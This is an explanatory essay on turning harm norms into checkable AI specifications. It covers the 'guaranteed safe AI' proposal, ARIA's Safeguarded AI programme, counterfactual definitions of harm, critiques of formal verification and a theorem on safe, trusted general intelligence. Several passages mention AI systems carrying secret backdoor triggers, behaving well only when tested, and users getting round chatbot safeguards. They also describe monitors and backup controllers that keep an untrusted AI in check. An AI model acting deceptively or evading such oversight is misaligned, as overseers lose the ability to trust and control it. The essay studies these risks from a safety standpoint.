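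Even a machine that accepted every premise could prove the theorem and then ignore it. Kornai and colleagues link this problem to David Hume, who held that reason only serves the passions. An AI system may have one part that proves theorems and another that pursues goals, and its designers have to decide which controls the other. Kornai and colleagues have no settled answer, but they propose testing different designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems.

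### From a proved norm to a test

Suppose the argument succeeds completely. A program still could not search a trace for violations of the principle. In the Isabelle files, "good", "freedom and well-being" and "interferes with" are bare symbols that the premises connect to each other but not to anything a sensor could measure. Of the five steps from a derivation in words to a computable predicate, the proof takes care of the vocabulary, the logic and the hidden premises. Defining the terms over data and finding an algorithm remain to be done. To finish the job, someone would have to supply:

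- **A test for agents.** It would have to classify babies, dogs and chatbots.
- **A measure of freedom and well-being.** The encoding has a single property that a person either has or lacks. Gewirth's own account ranges from life and health to being able to rely on promises and having chances to learn.
- **A model of what else could have happened.** The interference premise depends on what was still possible, but a trace records only what took place.
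- **A way to identify who interfered.** The premise implies only that somebody did. If a landslide traps a walker and makes freedom impossible, it follows that some individual interfered.
- **A rule for conflicts.** Holding back an attacker restricts the attacker's freedom.

Kornai and colleagues agree that much work remains after the formal proof, including defining the key concepts and connecting them to ordinary words. Much depends on these definitions, as the word "interferes" shows.

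Suppose a program controls the doors in a hostel. At one in the morning it locks the door of Maria's room, with her inside, and at five it unlocks it. Maria sleeps until seven. The trace records when each door locks and unlocks, who is in each room, and every attempt to open a door from inside. Here are two possible definitions:

- **Lost options:** the program interferes with a person if it locks the door of a room while they are in it.
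- **Failed attempts:** the program interferes with a person if they try to leave a room and the door is locked.

Both are computable in one pass through the trace. Under the first, the program violated Maria's right at one o'clock, but under the second it didn't, because she never tried the door.

Both definitions are reasonable. The first fits the thought that a prisoner who likes the cell is still a prisoner, and that Maria lost something when the door was locked, as a fire at three o'clock would have shown. The second fits the thought that a restriction does no harm if nobody ever encounters it. The interference premise cannot decide between them because it makes the answer depend on whether Maria's freedom was still possible while the door was locked. People who think freedom means having options will say it was not, and people who think it means not being thwarted will say it was.

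Beyleveld's version of the principle covers only interference against a person's will. If Maria sleepwalks and had asked the hostel to lock her in, doing so would not violate the principle, even if she had rattled the handle at three. The trace would therefore also need a record of what she had agreed to.

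## Specifying harm in the guaranteed safe AI proposal

A locked door counted as interference under one reasonable definition of "interferes" but not under another. A general requirement that AI systems must not harm people would need a definition of harm that also works for medicines, power grids and advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems with mathematical guarantees for requirements this broad. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have both written books about the dangers of advanced AI.

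### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal pairs an AI system with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

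Suppose an AI system plans how much electricity each power station should generate over the next hour. It submits each plan with a proof that no power line will overload. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and passes the plan to the grid or rejects it. The gatekeeper never examines the AI system itself, so the system can be far too large to verify directly.

Where people are too complicated to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should allow a set of things they might do, and the plan must be safe for all of them. They also give a formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Approving plans for short periods keeps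 n small, and a monitor can detect signs that the model has gone wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Familiar cases fit most of the levels:

| Level | Specification | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | People judge whether the system is safe | Examiners assess an automated vehicle |
| 2 | An opaque AI system interprets a text in ordinary language | A language model compares answers with a refund policy |
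| 3 | People write formulas for limited properties | Memory safety |
| 4 | A logical formula uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | A curtain rule relies on a network that detects distress |
| 5 | AI writes a specification in parts, and people check every part | Experts correct all the rules that a model has extracted from a policy |
| 6 | People write formulas for comprehensive properties | A general definition of harm |
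| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in every situation | |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges that the upper levels are hard. For example, a specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it, so the world model would need enormous detail. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

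A proxy that is easier to measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, a health chatbot optimised to reduce hospital admissions could do so by persuading sick people to stay at home.

### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also train a network to misbehave when it receives a secret trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A sufficiently capable system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

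The guaranteed safe AI proposal compares AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The proposal would place the same burden of proof on developers of dangerous AI systems as on makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two main replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that the AI systems people fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be impossible if neither people nor machines could model the world accurately. The first reply is convincing, but the second shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI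 system, and not that people could understand or trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

The proposal's proponents also see political advantages. Regulators and the public can read a written specification and object to it. Rival countries could check a certificate without trusting each other, much as the parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's compliance. Once good specifications and tools exist, verifying the next system should cost much less, so developers would have less reason to cut corners.

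### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

The plan has since changed, as the programme's current director explains in a revised version from May 2026 (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). AI improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* adds that the original plan assumed developers might not make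 high-risk AI openly available, and that this assumption proved wrong.

ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for systems that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects of this kind continue. The first priority is now cybersecurity. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to test them adversarially. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

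On the 2024 scale, this is mostly a move towards level 3, where specifications are easiest to write. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. In one method, AI searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a water tank overflows at 10 metres, and let B be the water level minus 9. A verifier can check three facts: B is at most zero at the start, B is above zero whenever the tank overflows, and the controller never lets B rise above zero. Together these facts prove that the tank never overflows, so nobody has to trace every possible future.

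Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects the hard work to move from proofs to specifications, so the programme also funds research on how people with different interests can agree on acceptable risks. One possible specification in the revised plan is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

A specification needs a causal model to represent what would have happened if a system had done nothing. A causal model is a set of equations that determine each variable from others, so that someone can change one variable and recalculate the rest. In 2022, two teams used such models to define harm.

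Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If u(o) is a number that measures how good outcome o is for a person, the basic idea is:

harm = max(0, u(outcome under the default action) − u(actual outcome)).

Suppose 100 patients have the same illness, and 50 of them would recover without treatment. Treatment A has no side effects and saves 30 of the 50 who would otherwise die. Treatment B cures the illness in everyone, but 20 of the 100 patients have a fatal reaction to it. Either way, 80 patients recover. If the reaction is equally common among all kinds of patient, the full picture is:

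| Patients | No treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Recover | Recover | Recover |
| 10 | Recover | Recover | Die |
| 24 | Die | Recover | Recover |
| 6 | Die | Recover | Die |
| 16 | Die | Die | Recover |
| 4 | Die | Die | Die |

A specification that mentions only the recovery rate cannot distinguish A from B, but B kills 10 patients who would have lived without it. Let u be 1 for recovery and 0 for death. With no treatment as the default, A harms nobody and B harms 10 patients, which fits the common view that doctors should first do no harm. Other defaults give other verdicts:

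| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by A | Harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment A | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment B | 40 | 16 | 0 |

If B is the standard treatment and the default, a doctor who switches everyone to A harms 16 patients, while one who stays with B harms none. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who refuses to treat anyone harms nobody, although 50 patients die.

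The verdict also depends on the utilities. Suppose everyone who recovers on A is left partially deaf, an outcome with a utility of 0.7. Compared with no treatment, A then harms the 50 patients who would have recovered anyway by 0.3 each. That totals 15, compared with 10 for B, so A is worse. If partial deafness has a utility of 0.9 instead, A's total is 5 and B is worse again. The verdict switches at 0.8, where five cases of partial deafness count as much as one death. Someone therefore has to decide how to weigh partial deafness against death before a verifier can start.

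Even with the default and the utilities settled, data may not determine how much harm a treatment does. A randomised trial would reveal the three recovery rates (50%, 80% and 80%) but not the table of patients, because nobody can both receive a treatment and go without it. Compared with no treatment, the same rates are consistent with B harming nobody, if all 20 patients who die under B would have died anyway, or harming 20, if all of them would have recovered. The figure of 10 requires an assumption in the world model that the fatal reaction is unrelated to how ill the patient is, and accurate predictions of recovery rates would not confirm that assumption.

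Richens and colleagues leave these choices to the person who uses the definition. They argue that a question such as "Did the treatment harm the patient?" is ambiguous until someone states what the treatment is being compared with, and that the fault lies in the question, not the formal definition. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it means that whoever chooses the default decides much of what the norm requires.

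Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility*, d, instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than d and the action caused it in place of a better outcome. Halpern later joined the 2024 proposal. The same team's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) defines when action x, rather than an alternative x′, causes outcome o rather than o′:

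1. The action x and the outcome o both occurred.
2. If x′ had replaced x, while some set of other variables kept the values they actually had, the outcome would have been o′.
3. The description of x includes nothing unnecessary.

The second condition matters when something else would have caused the same outcome. Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient a fatal dose, and a second robot would have given the same dose if the first had not. If we simply compare the first robot's action with doing nothing, it did no harm, because the patient would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the second robot gave nothing. The patient would then have lived without the first robot's dose, so that dose caused the death. Richens and colleagues let users restrict the comparison to particular causal paths, which could give the same result.

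This approach gives yet another result for the two treatments. If d is 1 and doctors may choose any of the three options, A and B each harm 16 patients, because each causes 16 deaths that another option would have prevented. If d is 0, neither treatment harms anyone, because no outcome is worse than death.

The do-nothing comparison in the Safeguarded AI plan also suits some systems better than others. A power grid would soon fail if nobody balanced supply and demand, so a controller that blacked out a city might count as harmless by this standard. A comparison with the grid's present operators would be more useful.

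### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Dickson argues that biology is harder still, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people means simulating a human body, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

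Ammann, who helped write the 2024 proposal, replies that a model has to be correct but need not be precise. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact temperature. Showing that none of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it cannot infect people. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is still too hard to carry out in full.

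This answers the demand for a complete simulation of the body, but it also replaces "harmful" with "able to enter a human cell". DNA can be dangerous in other ways, for example by carrying the instructions for a toxin.

Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's authors, suggests a simpler approach for machines that make DNA, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. Whether a sequence is on the list is a computable predicate. The board uses ordinary scientific judgement to decide what is harmful, and the proof shows only that the machine keeps to the list. The 2024 proposal had described a more ambitious AI system, which would verify for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses was below a set limit.

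*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a more general objection. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal verification but thinks the three-part design hasn't solved the problem of safety, only "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

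Ammann answers that moving the problem helps because it puts the assumptions where other people can inspect them. The example of the two treatments supports both the objection and this answer. The formal definition makes the disputed choice of a default visible, so a doctor who disagrees can say so. But inspecting the definition would not show whether the reaction to B is independent of the illness. Medical research has to establish that, and it would be needed even without a formal definition.

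The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is solid and the behaviour is not chaotic, as in electrical grids and supply chains. It is unsuited to chatbots, because ordinary language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use narrow, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that they matter.

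The complaint is a fair criticism of the 2024 proposal, which was justified by the dangers of systems more intelligent than people, but it applies less to the programme as it stands in 2026. Ammann argues that many narrow guarantees could add up to broad protection, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a rogue AI system or person could do. For example, if a water company's control software has no exploitable bugs, attackers cannot use bugs to get in, whatever they intend, and this guarantee does not require a definition of harm.

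A backup controller is another way to avoid a general definition of harm. Suppose a capable but untrusted AI system runs a chemical plant, and a simple, verified controller can always bring the plant to a safe stop from certain states. At each step, a monitor checks whether the AI system's next moves would keep the plant within those states, and switches to the backup if they would not. The specification then only has to describe the states from which the backup can recover. This works for a machine that can be stopped safely, but not for bad medical advice, which nobody can take back once the patient has acted on it.

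Dantas and colleagues found that monitoring a system as it runs is the most mature approach for AI agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies they reviewed, blocking most individual unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

### Can a safe and trusted system be generally intelligent?

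A theorem from 2025 seems to threaten the whole project. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define the terms as follows:

- **Safe:** the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people assume that the system is safe.
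- **Generally intelligent:** the system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Assume that A itself always gives an answer, and consider a program G that asks A about G:

1. If A answers that G always stops, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops immediately.
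2. If A gave that answer, it would therefore be false. Since A is safe, it never gives it.
3. So G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, but A can never output that conclusion, because doing so would make it false. People can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not generally intelligent under the definition.

The proof is correct, but its result depends mostly on the definitions. Safety here means truthfulness, so a system that accurately explained how to poison a reservoir would count as safe. General intelligence requires some chance of success on every problem that people can provably solve, so having no chance on a single contrived program is enough to disqualify a system. The same argument applies to people. Suppose a mathematician never makes a false claim, and a program runs forever exactly when the mathematician says it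 will stop. Everyone else can work out that the program stops, but the mathematician cannot truthfully say so. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior in general.

Panigrahy and Sharan's result also holds under a looser definition of safety, in which a system gives probabilities and counts as safe if they are within 0.25 of the truth. For any such system that always finishes, they construct a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system never gives an answer. If the system is improved to handle that program, there is another that the improved system cannot handle.

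They acknowledge that these are worst cases, as in Rice's theorem, and that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They add that looser, practical definitions may be compatible with one another. A gatekeeper can reject a program like G.

### Norms left in prose

OpenAI states its general norms in ordinary language in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version published on 29 October 2026 is organised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

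According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That description does not specify a default action or utilities. A text that a language model interprets is at level 2 on the 2024 scale.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody fully anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. A care robot that followed this guidance could warn an undressed user that people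 might see in, listen to their reason for wanting the curtains open, and then open them.

The Model Spec also has some of the structure of a formal rule system. It ranks instructions by their source, and no developer or user can override the top-level principles. In October, OpenAI moved one of these principles, that models should control and communicate side effects, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

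The ranking settles conflicts between instructions from different sources, but Mowshowitz notes that the five values also often conflict with each other. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases.

The choice between treatments A and B is a difficult case. Without first settling on a default, a model that followed the Model Spec well could tell a hospital that B kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and ask how much that matters to the doctors and patients. But nobody can prove in advance that the model will mention those deaths. OpenAI can test the model with many wordings of the question and read the answers, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider this kind of evidence too weak for dangerous systems.
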